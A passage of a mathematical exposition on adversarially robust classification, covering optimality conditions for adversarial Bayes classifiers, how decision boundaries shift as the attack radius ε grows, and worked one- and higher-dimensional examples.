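Suppose someone proposes a rule A and an attack that produces P0* and P1*. Write η* for the probability of class 1 at a point of the attacked data. Frank gives conditions, known as complementary slackness, that hold exactly when the rule and the attack are both optimal. The attack must stay within ε for each class, and it must satisfy

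P0*(A) = P0(A^ε) and P1*(A^c) = P1((A^c)^ε).

Under these two equations, the attacker succeeds wherever it can. Apart from sets of probability zero, every class 0 point that starts within ε of A ends up in A, and every class 1 point that starts within ε of A^c ends up in A^c.

The rule must also satisfy

η* ≥ 1/2 on A and η* ≤ 1/2 on A^c

at almost every point of the attacked data. A is then a Bayes classifier for these data, so no other rule could do better against this attack.

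The conditions follow from the chain of inequalities given earlier. The adversarial risk of A is at least its risk on the attacked data, which is at least the Bayes risk of those data. The two equations make the first two risks equal, and the condition on η* makes the last two equal. The adversarial risk of A then equals a lower bound for every rule, so A is optimal. The conditions are also necessary, because the minimax theorem makes the first and last risks equal for any optimal rule and any optimal attack.

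Every optimal rule is therefore a Bayes classifier for the data produced by the same optimal attack. Two optimal rules can assign different labels to the attacked data only where η* = 1/2.

### A conditional probability for attacked data

A Bayes classifier for the optimally attacked data is not always an adversarial Bayes classifier. In the two-point example, all attacked data lie at 0.75ε, where η* = 0.6. The rule that assigns label 1 to this point and label 0 to the rest of the line is a Bayes classifier for the attacked data. Its adversarial risk is 1, since the attacker can leave the class 1 point at 0 and move the class 0 point to 0.75ε. The attacked data determine the best label only at 0.75ε, but the adversarial risk also depends on the labels at other points.

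The remedy is to extend η* to a function η̂ on the whole space. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) uses such a function, which equals η* almost everywhere on the attacked data. Frank and Niles-Weed had already shown that this function exists together with a suitable optimal attack. The attack makes points look as much like the other class as possible by moving almost every class 0 point to where η̂ is highest within ε of its starting position, and almost every class 1 point to where η̂ is lowest within that distance.

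The threshold rule assigns label 1 to the set A = {η̂ > 1/2}. If a class 0 point has any point of A within reach, the highest value of η̂ within reach is above 1/2. The attack moves the data point to a place with that value, which lies in A, so P0*(A) = P0(A^ε). The same reasoning with lowest values covers class 1. Since η̂ agrees with η* on the attacked data, A is also a Bayes classifier for that data. All the conditions therefore hold, and A is an adversarial Bayes classifier. The argument also works with ≥ in place of >, so {η̂ ≥ 1/2} is optimal too.

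Frank describes these sets as the minimal and maximal optimal rules. Among all optimal rules, {η̂ > 1/2} misclassifies the least class 0 mass and the most class 1 mass under attack, and {η̂ ≥ 1/2} does the reverse. This is because any optimal rule A must contain the attacked data with η* > 1/2, up to probability zero, so P0*(A) is at least P0*({η̂ > 1/2}). By the matching conditions, these quantities are the class 0 errors of A and {η̂ > 1/2} under attack.

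This ordering by errors differs slightly from the ordering by inclusion described earlier. In the two-point example, η̂ = 0.6 on the whole line meets the requirements, and its threshold rule labels everything 1. So does η̂ = 0.6 up to ε and 0.3 beyond, which gives the cut at ε. The smallest optimal rule by inclusion is smaller than both, since it assigns label 1 only between −ε and ε. All three rules have the same errors under attack. Any set between the smallest rule and {η̂ > 1/2} also has the same errors, because its expansion lies between their expansions, and its complement's expansion lies between those of their complements. The two versions of "smallest" therefore differ only on a degenerate set, any part of which can take either label without changing the adversarial risk. The same is true of "largest".

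When the attacked data have no mass at η* = 1/2, the two threshold rules have the same errors. The uniqueness test discussed later under ties relies on this fact.

### Two normal classes with unequal weights

Suppose both classes are normally distributed with standard deviation σ and means μ0 < μ1, and class 1 has weight λ. A natural attack shifts all of class 0 to the right by ε and all of class 1 to the left by ε. Bhagoji and colleagues used shifts of this kind for equally weighted classes, including in many dimensions. With unequal weights, this attack also yields the optimal rule as long as 2ε < μ1 − μ0.

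After the shifts, the means are μ0 + ε and μ1 − ε. Their midpoint is still (μ0 + μ1)/2, but the distance between them has shrunk to μ1 − μ0 − 2ε. The squares in the two normal densities cancel, which leaves

ln(p1*(x) / p0*(x)) = ln(λ / (1 − λ)) + (μ1 − μ0 − 2ε)(x − (μ0 + μ1)/2) / σ².

This is a straight line in x with a positive slope. It crosses zero at

a(ε) = (μ0 + μ1)/2 + σ² ln((1 − λ)/λ) / (μ1 − μ0 − 2ε),

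so the Bayes classifier for the attacked data assigns label 1 from a(ε) upwards.

No attack on this rule does better than the two shifts. A class 0 point can end up in the half-line only if it starts at or above a(ε) − ε, and the shift to the right moves all such points there. A class 1 point can end up outside the half-line only if it starts below a(ε) + ε, and the shift to the left moves all such points outside. The half-line is therefore an adversarial Bayes classifier. At the cut, p0(a − ε) = p1(a + ε), which agrees with the condition that García Trillos and Murray derived for boundary points by considering small displacements of the boundary.

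The results below are for means −1 and 1, σ = 1 and λ = 0.3. The "Bayes cut", at 0.42, is optimal without an attacker.

| ε | Distance between attacked means | Optimal cut | Least adversarial risk | Adversarial risk of the Bayes cut | Ordinary risk of the optimal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.42 | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.139 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.253 | 0.265 | 0.154 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.69 | 0.296 | 0.346 | 0.229 |
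| 1 | 0 | none, all labelled 0 | 0.300 | 0.434 | 0.300 |

Halving the distance between the attacked means doubles the distance of the cut from the midpoint. The attack makes an input's position less informative, so an input must be farther from the midpoint to outweigh the fact that class 0 is more common. At x = 0.42, for instance, η is 0.5, but η̂ is only 0.40 when ε = 0.5. With equal weights, the logarithm in the formula is zero and the cut stays at the midpoint, as Pydi and Jog found.

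At ε = 0.75, the optimal cut is past the mean of class 1, and the rule misclassifies about 76% of class 1 even without an attack. In return, it misclassifies fewer points from the much larger class 0 under attack. The Bayes cut does worse under this attack than labelling everything 0, which has a risk of 0.3 at every ε.

As 2ε approaches the distance between the means, the cut moves off to infinity, to the right if λ is below 1/2 and to the left if λ is above 1/2. When 2ε equals that distance, the attack shifts both classes to the same mean, so the attacked densities differ only by their weights and η* = λ at every point. The optimal rule then labels everything 0 if λ is below 1/2, with risk λ, and labels everything 1 if λ is above 1/2.

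For still larger ε, the formula for a(ε) no longer applies. Shifting each class by the full ε would move the class means past each other and make the slope of the log ratio negative. The attacker does better by shifting each class only half the distance between the means, which is within the limit and makes the classes coincide again. The least adversarial risk therefore stays at the weight of the lighter class.

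With equal weights, η̂ is 1/2 everywhere when 2ε is at least the distance between the means. The set {η̂ > 1/2} is then empty and {η̂ ≥ 1/2} is the whole line, so the two threshold rules assign opposite labels to every input, and both have adversarial risk 1/2.

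## How far the boundary moves in one dimension

In one dimension, a typical classifier assigns label 1 on some intervals and label 0 in the gaps between them, so it is determined by the intervals' endpoints. Minimizing the adversarial risk requires choosing both the number of endpoints and their locations. Choosing the locations is easier, because moving an endpoint slightly changes the adversarial risk by an amount that depends on the class densities at only two points.

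### The condition at an endpoint

Suppose that every interval and every gap is longer than 2ε. The ε-expansion of an interval from a to b runs from a − ε to b + ε. The gap after it ends where the next interval starts, at a′, and its expansion runs from b − ε to a′ + ε. The adversarial risk is therefore a sum of terms

∫_{a−ε}^{b+ε} p0 dx for each interval, and ∫_{b−ε}^{a′+ε} p1 dx for each gap.

Moving b to the right by a small δ exposes the class 0 points just beyond b + ε, which have a mass of about δ p0(b + ε). It also puts the class 1 points just beyond b − ε out of the attacker's reach, and these have a mass of about δ p1(b − ε). If the two masses differed, shifting b one way or the other would lower the risk. An optimal rule with continuous densities therefore satisfies

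p0(b + ε) = p1(b − ε) at every right endpoint b, and

p1(a + ε) = p0(a − ε) at every left endpoint a.

When ε = 0, both conditions become p0 = p1, the condition for the Bayes classifier's boundary. Under attack, the class 1 density at a distance ε inside the interval must equal the class 0 density at a distance ε outside it.

These first-order conditions also hold at points where the risk is at a local maximum. If the densities are differentiable, the second-order conditions exclude such points:

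p0′(b + ε) − p1′(b − ε) ≥ 0 and p1′(a + ε) − p0′(a − ε) ≥ 0.

The formula for the risk relies on the assumption about lengths. If a gap is shorter than 2ε, every class 0 point in it is already exposed, so moving an endpoint slightly into the gap exposes no more of them. García Trillos and Murray showed that an optimal rule satisfies the first-order conditions when ε is small. Frank extended this to every ε by proving that, when both classes have densities, each optimal rule on the line agrees, except on a degenerate set, with a rule whose intervals and gaps are all longer than 2ε.

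### Following an endpoint as ε grows

The first-order condition holds at each ε, so differentiating it with respect to ε shows how the endpoint moves. For a right endpoint b(ε), the chain rule gives

p0′(b + ε)(db/dε + 1) = p1′(b − ε)(db/dε − 1),

and solving for the speed gives

db/dε = − [p0′(b + ε) + p1′(b − ε)] / [p0′(b + ε) − p1′(b − ε)].

The equation for a left endpoint is the same with the two classes swapped:

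da/dε = − [p1′(a + ε) + p0′(a − ε)] / [p1′(a + ε) − p0′(a − ε)].

García Trillos and Murray start these equations from the boundary of the Bayes classifier. Each endpoint has its own equation, so a standard numerical solver can track the endpoint without searching over sets. The denominator is the quantity in the second-order condition, and the equation breaks down if it falls to zero.

At ε = 0, the speed of a right endpoint is −ρ′(b) / [p0′(b) − p1′(b)]. The denominator is positive where the more likely class changes from 1 to 0, so the endpoint starts to move towards lower data density. A rough calculation explains this speed. Shifting the endpoint by δ from the Bayes boundary adds about ½(p0′ − p1′)δ² to the ordinary risk and changes the mass of vulnerable points by about ερ′δ. The sum is smallest at δ = −ερ′/(p0′ − p1′), which is ε times the speed above. At this δ, the added ordinary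 risk is about ½ε²ρ′²/(p0′ − p1′), so halving a small ε cuts it to about a quarter.

An endpoint can move by more than ε. The fraction in the equation for b is larger than 1 in absolute value exactly when p0′(b + ε) and p1′(b − ε) have the same sign. The endpoint therefore moves faster than ε grows when both densities are rising or both are falling at those points, and no faster otherwise.

An example from García Trillos and Murray has an endpoint of each kind. The classes are equally likely, class 1 is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and class 0 is normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The Bayes classifier assigns label 1 between −2.57 and 1.24. At the right endpoint, class 1's density falls from left to right while class 0's rises, and the endpoint initially moves outwards at 0.73 times the rate at which ε grows. At the left endpoint, both densities rise from left to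 right, and the endpoint initially moves outwards at 2.6 times that rate. At ε = 0.5, the optimal interval runs from −3.92 to 1.68, so the left endpoint has moved by 1.35 and the right endpoint by 0.44.

### When the equation gives the global optimum

Satisfying the conditions at each endpoint does not make a rule optimal, because a rule with different endpoints, or fewer of them, may have a lower risk. García Trillos and Murray prove that following the equations from the Bayes boundary does give the least adversarial risk among all rules, for every ε up to some positive ε0, under three assumptions:

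- both densities have continuous derivatives on the whole line;
- p0 and p1 are equal and positive at only finitely many points;
- at each of these points, p0 and p1 have different slopes.

The last assumption means that the densities cross rather than just touch. It makes the denominators nonzero at ε = 0, and by continuity they stay nonzero for small ε. If each class is a finite mixture of normal distributions, the assumptions hold for almost every choice of means and variances. The theorem does not give a value for ε0, but García Trillos and Murray note that one could bound it using the sizes and slopes of the densities.

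The proof pairs points of opposite classes that are at most 2ε apart, as in the transport formula for the least risk. Near a right endpoint b, it starts by pairing class 1 at b − ε with class 0 at b + ε, which are exactly 2ε apart and have equal densities. To the left of these positions, class 1 is denser, so an equal mass takes up a shorter stretch of class 1 than of class 0. Partners therefore get closer together as the pairing continues left, until they coincide. To the right, class 0 is denser, and partners get closer in the same way. Further from the endpoint, each point of the rarer class has a partner at its own location. The total paired mass equals the adversarial risk of the rule, so the rule is optimal.

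This argument also suggests that the method should fail when the stretches of the line that the pairing uses around two neighbouring endpoints meet. García Trillos and Murray expect the shape of the optimal rule to change then, and the differential equation cannot follow such a change because it keeps the number of endpoints fixed. According to work by Aiken and colleagues that Frank describes, under reasonable assumptions the rule can change abruptly in only three ways: pieces merge, a piece disappears, or an endpoint jumps.

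### A procedure for finding every optimal rule

Frank's procedure works for any ε and does not start from the Bayes classifier. It has four steps:

1. Find every point that satisfies the first- and second-order conditions for a left endpoint, and every point that satisfies them for a right endpoint.
2. Use these points to form every possible set whose intervals and gaps are all longer than 2ε, including the empty set and the whole line.
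3. Work out which of these sets, if they were optimal, would differ from each other only on a degenerate set. Keep one set from each such group.
4. Compute the adversarial risk of each remaining set. Those with the lowest risk are optimal.

The list includes every optimal rule, up to differences on a degenerate set, because every optimal rule has a version whose intervals and gaps are longer than 2ε. Any point where the relevant densities jump must also be listed, because the conditions assume the densities are continuous there.

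Two of Frank's results shorten the work when the data fill a single interval. We can ignore endpoints within ε of either end of the data, because some equivalent optimal rule has no endpoints there. If both classes also occur throughout the interval, no two of the remaining candidates differ only by a degenerate set, so step 3 removes nothing.

Bhagoji et al. and Pydi and Jog used pairings, which can prove that a proposed rule is optimal but don't show whether other rules do equally well. Frank's list shows both, and in many examples it contains only a few sets.

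### A boundary that moves a little and then disappears

Frank applies the procedure to a distribution with straight-line densities on the interval from −1 to 1:

p0(x) = (1 + x)/6 and p1(x) = (1 − x)/3.

Class 0 has one third of the data and class 1 has two thirds. The densities cross at x = 1/3, so the Bayes classifier assigns label 1 to the left of 1/3 and label 0 to the right.

At a right endpoint, the first-order condition is (1 + b + ε)/6 = (1 − b + ε)/3, which gives b = (1 + ε)/3. The condition for a left endpoint gives a = (1 − ε)/3. The slopes are 1/6 for p0 and −1/3 for p1, so the second-order quantity is 1/2 at b and −1/2 at a. This rules out the left endpoint. Three candidates remain:

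| Rule | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|
| Label everything 0 | 2/3 |
| Label everything 1 | 1/3 |
| Label 1 up to (1 + ε)/3, label 0 beyond | (2/9)(1 + ε)² |

The cut has the lowest risk when (1 + ε)² is below 3/2, or ε is below √(3/2) − 1 ≈ 0.225. Above that value, the optimal rule labels the whole line 1. The formula for the cut applies only when b − ε and b + ε both lie inside the data, which holds for ε below 1/2. For larger ε, the constant rule remains optimal because, by Frank's result, the number of pieces cannot grow with ε.

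Moving the cut changes the adversarial and ordinary risks only slightly in this example. At ε = 0.2, the optimal cut is at 0.4 and has an adversarial risk of 0.320, while the Bayes cut at 1/3 has a risk of 0.321. Switching to a constant rule changes the ordinary risk much more. Just before the switch, the optimal cut is at 0.408 and the ordinary risk is 0.224, barely above the Bayes risk of 0.222. The constant rule misclassifies all of class 0 even without an attack, which raises the ordinary risk to 0.333.

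The cut at (1 + ε)/3 still satisfies both conditions up to ε = 1/2, so the switch shows up in the pairing argument but not in the differential equation. Each class 1 point beyond b − ε needs a class 0 partner beyond b + ε, and the data end at x = 1. This is only just possible when the class 1 mass beyond b − ε equals the class 0 mass beyond b + ε, which happens at exactly ε = √(3/2) − 1. For larger ε, some of these class 1 points have no partner, so the paired mass is less than the risk of the cut.

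### An interval that widens by more than ε

In another of Frank's examples, both classes are normal with mean 0, and class 1 has the smaller standard deviation. If the classes have equal weights, with σ1 = 1 and σ0 = 2, class 1 is denser near 0 and class 0 is denser in both tails, so the Bayes classifier assigns label 1 to an interval centred on 0.

After taking logarithms, the first-order condition for a right endpoint is

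(b − ε)²/2 − (b + ε)²/8 = ln 2, or 3b² − 10εb + 3ε² = 8 ln 2.

This quadratic equation has the roots

b = [5ε ± √(16ε² + 24 ln 2)] / 3.

The second-order quantity is a positive multiple of 3b − 5ε, which is positive for the larger root and negative for the smaller one, so only the larger root can be a right endpoint. By symmetry, the only possible left endpoint is −b. The candidates are the interval from −b to b, the half-line below b, the half-line above −b, the whole line and the empty set.

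To compare the interval with the half-line from −b upwards, subtract their adversarial risks. The half-line's risk is higher by

∫_b^∞ [p0(x + ε) − p1(x − ε)] dx.

The integrand is positive everywhere beyond the larger root, so the interval is better. By symmetry, the other half-line does equally badly, and the whole line exceeds the interval by twice this amount. With equal weights, the empty set has the same risk as the whole line. The interval is therefore optimal at every ε, with these results:

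| ε | Half-width of the optimal interval | Change from the Bayes interval | Least adversarial risk | Adversarial risk of the Bayes interval | Ordinary risk of the optimal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.36 | 0 | 0.339 | 0.339 | 0.339 |
| 0.25 | 1.82 | 0.46 | 0.408 | 0.423 | 0.353 |
| 0.5 | 2.35 | 0.99 | 0.455 | 0.519 | 0.389 |
| 1 | 3.57 | 2.21 | 0.494 | 0.741 | 0.463 |

At ε = 0.5, each endpoint has moved by almost 2ε, and the Bayes interval does worse than a constant rule, which has a risk of 0.5.

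The endpoints move this far because both densities fall away from the centre, so an endpoint further out has fewer points of either class near it to attack. For general spreads, the initial speed is (σ0² + σ1²)/(σ0² − σ1²), which is 5/3 here and always above 1. The speed increases with ε towards (σ0 + σ1)/(σ0 − σ1), which is 3 here. When the spreads are nearly equal, the classes are hard to tell apart over a wide region and the endpoint moves much faster, with an initial speed of about 10.5 for σ0 = 1.1 and σ1 = 1.

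Frank states that the interval is optimal at every ε whenever the weights make class 1 denser at the centre. This holds only if class 1 also has at least half of the data. Suppose class 1 has 40% of the data and the spreads are still 1 and 2. Class 1 is still denser at the centre, but labelling everything 0 has a risk of 0.4 at every ε, while the interval's risk passes 0.4 at ε of about 0.106 and reaches 0.59 at ε = 1. The interval is therefore optimal only for small ε when class 1 has less than half of the data.

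### When the boundary stays within ε

In most of Frank's examples, the boundary of the optimal adversarial classifier stays within ε of the Bayes boundary. Frank lists a fuller explanation of this as an open problem, and three propositions give partial answers.

Suppose that p0 and p1 are equal at a point z and continuous from z − r to z + r, and that one never falls there while the other never rises. Then for every ε up to r/2, each first-order condition has a solution within ε of z. For a left endpoint a, the condition is that p1(a + ε) − p0(a − ε) equals zero. If p1 is the density that never rises, this difference equals p0(z) − p0(z − 2ε) ≥ 0 at a = z − ε, and p1(z + 2ε) − p1(z) ≤ 0 at a = z + ε. The difference is continuous in a, so it is zero for some a in [z − ε, z + ε].

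This proposition locates a solution of the condition but doesn't establish that an optimal rule uses it. Its guarantee also holds only up to a limit on ε. In the earlier example of two normal classes with means −1 and 1 and weights 0.7 and 0.3, the densities slope in opposite directions only between the means. The Bayes cut at 0.42 is 0.58 from the nearer mean, so the guarantee covers ε up to 0.29. At ε = 0.75, which is beyond that limit, the optimal cut is 1.27 away from the Bayes cut.

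The other two propositions cover the endpoints of optimal rules directly, apart from differences on a degenerate set. One assumes that the data as a whole are uniform on a finite interval, and that η is continuous and equals 1/2 at only finitely many points. Every endpoint then lies within ε of a point where η = 1/2. This is because, with uniform data, the condition at a left endpoint a becomes η(a + ε) = 1 − η(a − ε). The two values of η lie on opposite sides of 1/2 or both equal it, so by continuity η equals 1/2 somewhere in [a − ε, a + ε].

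The last proposition assumes that the class of every data point is certain, so η is always 0 or 1, and that the data have a continuous, strictly positive density on an interval. If a left endpoint a were more than ε from the Bayes boundary, a − ε and a + ε would lie in a region with only one class. One side of the condition p1(a + ε) = p0(a − ε) would then be zero and the other positive, so the condition could not hold.

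Neither proposition covers the equal-mean example, where the data density decreases away from the centre and both classes occur everywhere.

If the boundary does stay within ε, Frank can bound the ordinary accuracy that the adversarial rule gives up. Suppose that a Bayes classifier B and an adversarial Bayes classifier A each consist of M intervals, that corresponding endpoints are at most ε apart, and that neither density exceeds K. Then

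R(A) − R(B) ≤ 4εMK.

The two rules disagree only on the intervals between corresponding endpoints. There are at most 2M of these intervals, each no longer than ε, and a wrong label at x adds |p1(x) − p0(x)| to the ordinary risk. Frank's bound uses 2K as the upper limit on this difference. Since neither density is negative, the difference is at most K, so the added risk is also at most 2εMK.

Even the smaller bound can be much larger than the actual loss, because the densities are almost equal near the Bayes boundary. In the straight-line example, M = 1 and K = 2/3, so at ε = 0.2 the smaller bound is 0.27. The actual loss is ε²/36, or about 0.001.

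The bound applies only if every endpoint of the Bayes classifier has a counterpart in the adversarial rule. At ε = 0.3 in the straight-line example, the optimal rule has no finite endpoint, so it trivially has none more than ε from the Bayes boundary. But the labels between 1/3 and 1 have changed, and the ordinary risk has risen by 0.11.

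## How the boundary moves in higher dimensions

In two or more dimensions, the boundary between the labels can curve. An attacker can then reach more space on one side than on the other, as the earlier perimeter calculation for a disc showed. The optimal boundary can therefore start to move even where the data are spread evenly, which does not happen in one dimension.

### The balance at a boundary point

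Let x be a point on the boundary of A, the region labelled 1, and let ν be the direction pointing straight out of A at x. In d dimensions, the boundary has d − 1 principal curvatures κ_i at x, which measure how sharply it bends in each principal direction. They are positive where A bulges outwards, and each equals 1/s if A is a ball of radius s. For now, the attacker's reach is a straight-line (Euclidean) distance.

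Suppose we push a small patch of the boundary, with area S, outwards by δ. This exposes the class 0 points that lie at distance ε outside the patch. They form a layer of thickness δ, but its area is S multiplied by every factor (1 + εκ_i), because the surface spreads out as we move away from a bulge. The push also protects the class 1 points at distance ε inside the patch, where the area is S multiplied by every factor (1 − εκ_i). At an optimal boundary, the two masses must be equal:

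p0(x + εν) ∏(1 + εκ_i) = p1(x − εν) ∏(1 − εκ_i).

García Trillos and Murray derived this condition for boundaries smooth enough that every nearby point has a single closest boundary point. In one dimension the boundary has no curvature, and the condition simplifies to the endpoint condition p0(b + ε) = p1(b − ε).

### The speed of the boundary

For small ε, we can expand both sides of the condition around the Bayes boundary, where p0 = p1. Write ∂_ν for the slope in the direction ν, and H for the sum of the principal curvatures, which is the mean curvature up to a constant factor. The boundary then moves outwards, per unit of ε, at the speed

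v = − [∂_νρ + ρH] / ∂_ν(p0 − p1).

When v is negative, A shrinks. The denominator is positive because class 0 becomes more likely as we leave A. The formula printed in García Trillos and Murray's paper has p1 − p0 in the denominator, which would make a disc grow if ν points outwards. Their calculation for a ball and their perimeter calculation both agree with the order used here.

The term ∂_νρ, which also appears in one dimension, moves the boundary towards places with less data. The term ρH pulls in bulges and fills in dents. It is zero on a flat boundary and on a saddle whose two curvatures cancel. The denominator measures how sharply one class gives way to the other across the boundary. If the change is gradual, relabelling a thin layer next to the boundary causes few extra ordinary errors, so the boundary moves further.

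The density and curvature terms can oppose each other. In the earlier equal-mean example on the line, with standard deviations 1 and 2, each endpoint initially moved outwards at 5/3 times the rate at which ε grew. In d dimensions, with the same spreads in every direction, the Bayes region is a ball, and its radius initially grows at the rate

v = 5/3 − (d − 1) / (d ln 2).

This is 0.95 in the plane and 0.70 in three dimensions. The data still become sparser away from the centre, which pulls the boundary outwards, but the curvature partly offsets this.

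### A penalty on the length of the boundary

The same speed comes from a problem with no attacker in it. García Trillos and Murray considered the rule that minimises

R(A) + ε ∫_{∂A} ρ dS,

which is the ordinary risk plus ε times the length or area of the boundary, counted more heavily where there are more data. At an optimal boundary, its first-order condition is

p0 − p1 + ε(∂_νρ + ρH) = 0.

Differentiating this with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives the formula for v. A weak attack therefore changes the Bayes classifier in the same way as a small penalty on each unit of boundary. The two problems differ for larger ε, where the exact problem requires the nonlocal perimeter described earlier.

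The curvature term also connects the problem to mean curvature flow, in which a surface moves at a speed equal to its curvature and so reduces its area as fast as possible. García Trillos and Murray used a modified version of a standard numerical scheme for that flow to follow an S-shaped Bayes boundary in the plane. They warn that the flow is only a guide because the denominator in v varies along the boundary.

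### A disc that shrinks and then disappears

A disc shows the effect of curvature alone. Suppose the data are spread evenly over a disc of radius 2 in the plane, and at distance r from the centre

p1 = (2 − r)/2 and p0 = r/2,

both divided by 4π so that the total probability is 1. Class 0 then has two thirds of the data. The classes are equally likely at r = 1, so the Bayes classifier assigns label 1 to the disc of radius 1.

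Here ∂_νρ = 0, and at r = 1 both H and the ratio of ρ to the slope of p0 − p1 are 1. The formula therefore gives v = −1, so the disc initially loses ε from its radius. The exact condition for a disc of radius s compares the circles at s + ε and s − ε:

(s + ε)² = (s − ε)(2 − s + ε), or s² − s + ε + ε² = 0.

The larger root is s = [1 + √(1 − 4ε − 4ε²)]/2, which is 0.874 at ε = 0.1. The smaller root is a local maximum of the risk.

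| ε | Radius of the optimal disc | Least adversarial risk | Adversarial risk of the Bayes disc | Ordinary risk of the optimal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.05 | 0.944 | 0.275 | 0.276 | 0.251 |
| 0.1 | 0.874 | 0.299 | 0.303 | 0.254 |
| 0.15 | 0.778 | 0.322 | 0.331 | 0.260 |
| 0.2 | none, all labelled 0 | 0.333 | 0.360 | 0.333 |

Labelling everything 0 has a risk of 1/3 at every ε. The disc's risk reaches that value at ε ≈ 0.178, when its radius is still 0.70. Beyond that, the optimal rule has no disc, and the ordinary risk jumps from 0.268 to 0.333. The condition for s still has a solution up to ε ≈ 0.207, so following the boundary equation alone would miss the change, as it did in the straight-line example.

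No other shape does better than these rules. Rotating an optimal rule about the centre gives another optimal rule, so the labels of the largest optimal rule must depend only on r. This reduces the problem to one dimension, with class masses r²/4 and r(2 − r)/4 per unit of radius. Frank's procedure, applied to these masses, leaves three candidates: the disc, the rule that labels everything 0, and the rule that labels everything 1, which has a risk of 2/3.

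The perimeter penalty gives a similar but not identical answer. Its optimal radius s satisfies s² − s + ε = 0, which gives s ≈ 0.887 at ε = 0.1. The disc disappears at ε = 0.1875.

García Trillos and Murray calculated that, in d dimensions, the radius of the ball in this example initially shrinks d − 1 times as fast as ε grows. In 100 dimensions, an attack with an ε of one thousandth of the radius would therefore shrink the radius by roughly a tenth.

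### When following the equation is justified

The formula for v describes the boundary only at ε = 0. For larger ε, the full equation also involves the rates at which the normal directions and curvatures change, which makes it a difficult partial differential equation. García Trillos and Murray proved that if this equation has a smooth solution, then for small enough ε that solution minimises the adversarial risk among all rules, but they did not prove that a solution exists. Their theorem requires that the densities have bounded first and second derivatives and that the slope of p0 − p1 stays above some positive constant along the Bayes boundary.

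The proof reuses the pairing from the one-dimensional case. It treats each straight line that crosses the boundary at a right angle as a separate one-dimensional problem, with densities adjusted for how the surface spreads. Pairing points along each line then shows that no rule can have a lower risk.

Smooth densities do not guarantee a smooth Bayes boundary. García Trillos and Murray give the example of four equal Gaussian distributions in the plane, with class 1 centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and class 0 at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The classes are equally likely on both axes, so the boundary is a cross. At its centre, the boundary has no single normal direction and the gradient of p0 − p1 is zero.

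### Bounds on the distance from the Bayes boundary

Nobody knows in general whether an optimal adversarial boundary is smooth, so a bound that covers every optimal rule cannot start from curvature. Morris and colleagues proved such bounds for the Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from any point of one region to the other region. They restrict it to a bounded part K of the space:

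d_K(A, B) = the larger of sup_{x ∈ A∩K} d(x, B) and sup_{x ∈ B∩K} d(x, A).

This is a strict measure of agreement. A thin spike of A far from B has little area but makes the distance large.

Let A_0 be the Bayes region and A_ε any optimal region under attack. Morris and colleagues show that

- d_K(A_ε, A_0) ≤ C√ε if the boundary of A_0 is locally Lipschitz, which allows corners but not cusps;
- d_K(A_ε, A_0) ≤ Cε if the boundary is smooth, which for straight-line distance means that its normal direction turns at a bounded rate.

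The constant C depends on the densities, the norm, the dimension and K. Both bounds assume that the densities are continuous, data occur everywhere, and the densities change at a bounded rate near the Bayes boundary. They also assume that the gap between p0 and p1 grows at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. This last condition makes the Bayes classifier unique. The condition fails in the cross example, where the gap near the centre is much smaller than the distance to the nearest axis.

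The proof shows that if the optimal set A_ε contained a point too far from A_0, the rule could be improved. Let D be the point's distance from A_0. Choose a ball of radius r near this point and outside A_0, and relabel everything within r + ε of its centre as 0. The class 0 points in the ball are now safe, and the newly exposed class 1 points all lie within r + 2ε of the centre. To compare the two masses, stretch the ball of radius r onto the ball of radius r + 2ε, which moves no point by more than 2ε and multiplies volumes by (1 + 2ε/r)^d, or about 1 + 2dε/r. Relabelling therefore lowers the risk if the gap between p0 and p1 in the ball, which is of order D, exceeds a loss of order ε + ε/r.

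The two rates depend on the size of the largest ball that fits beside the Bayes boundary without crossing it. If A_0 may have corners, the proof can only use a ball of radius proportional to D, since a larger one might cross the boundary. The gap then exceeds the loss when D is larger than a constant multiple of ε/D, which means D² is larger than a constant multiple of ε. If the boundary is smooth, a ball of fixed radius fits, and the gap exceeds the loss once D is larger than a constant multiple of ε.

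Half of the argument shows, without assuming smoothness, that A_ε stays within order √ε of A_0 and contains every point of A_0 that is deeper inside than that. The Lipschitz condition rules out long, thin parts of A_0, which the optimal rule could drop entirely, leaving their tips far from A_ε.

Morris and colleagues report that an earlier paper by Morris and Murray had a bound of order ε^(1/(d+2)). In 100 dimensions, making ε a hundred times smaller reduces that bound by only about 4%, whereas it makes √ε ten times smaller. The dimension still affects the constant C. For smooth boundaries, C grows in proportion to d when the rest of the problem stays fixed, much like the speed d − 1 of the shrinking ball. The ball example also confirms that order ε is the best possible rate, since even in the plane the radius falls by more than ε.

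Morris and colleagues state their bounds for every ε up to 1, but the bounds are informative only when ε is small. The proof covers ε below some threshold, then handles larger ε by enlarging the constant to exceed the size of K. This second step fails if the optimal region has vanished, as the disc does at ε ≈ 0.178, because the distance from A_0 to an empty set is not finite.

### Why corners cost more

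At a corner the curvature is infinite, so the formula for v gives no finite speed. Once the corner has been rounded to a radius r, its curvature is 1/r and it retreats at a speed proportional to 1/r. The distance it has retreated is proportional to r, so that distance grows at a rate inversely proportional to itself, and therefore grows like √ε.

Morris and colleagues reach the same rate by comparing the risk removed by shortening the boundary with the risk added by mislabeling points. They consider a right-angled corner in the plane and assume that the gap between the densities equals the distance to the boundary. Rounding the corner with an arc of radius r shortens the boundary by (2 − π/2)r, or 0.43r. If each unit of length adds ε to the total risk, this lowers the risk by 0.43εr. The rounding also mislabels an area of order r², where the gap is of order r, so the ordinary risk rises by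 order r³, or 0.019r³ after integration. The total is smallest at r ≈ 2.7√ε, where the tip of the corner has retreated by about 1.1√ε. At ε = 0.01 this is 0.11, about eleven times the attacker's reach.

This calculation is heuristic because it replaces the adversarial risk with the perimeter penalty and considers only circular arcs, but it suggests that √ε cannot be improved for regions with corners.

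### How the attack norm changes the answer

Whether a corner increases adversarial risk depends on the shape of the set that the attacker can reach from each point. This set is a disc under the ℓ2 norm and an axis-aligned square under the ℓ∞ norm. Expanding an axis-aligned square under the ℓ∞ norm gives a larger square, with no rounding at the corners.

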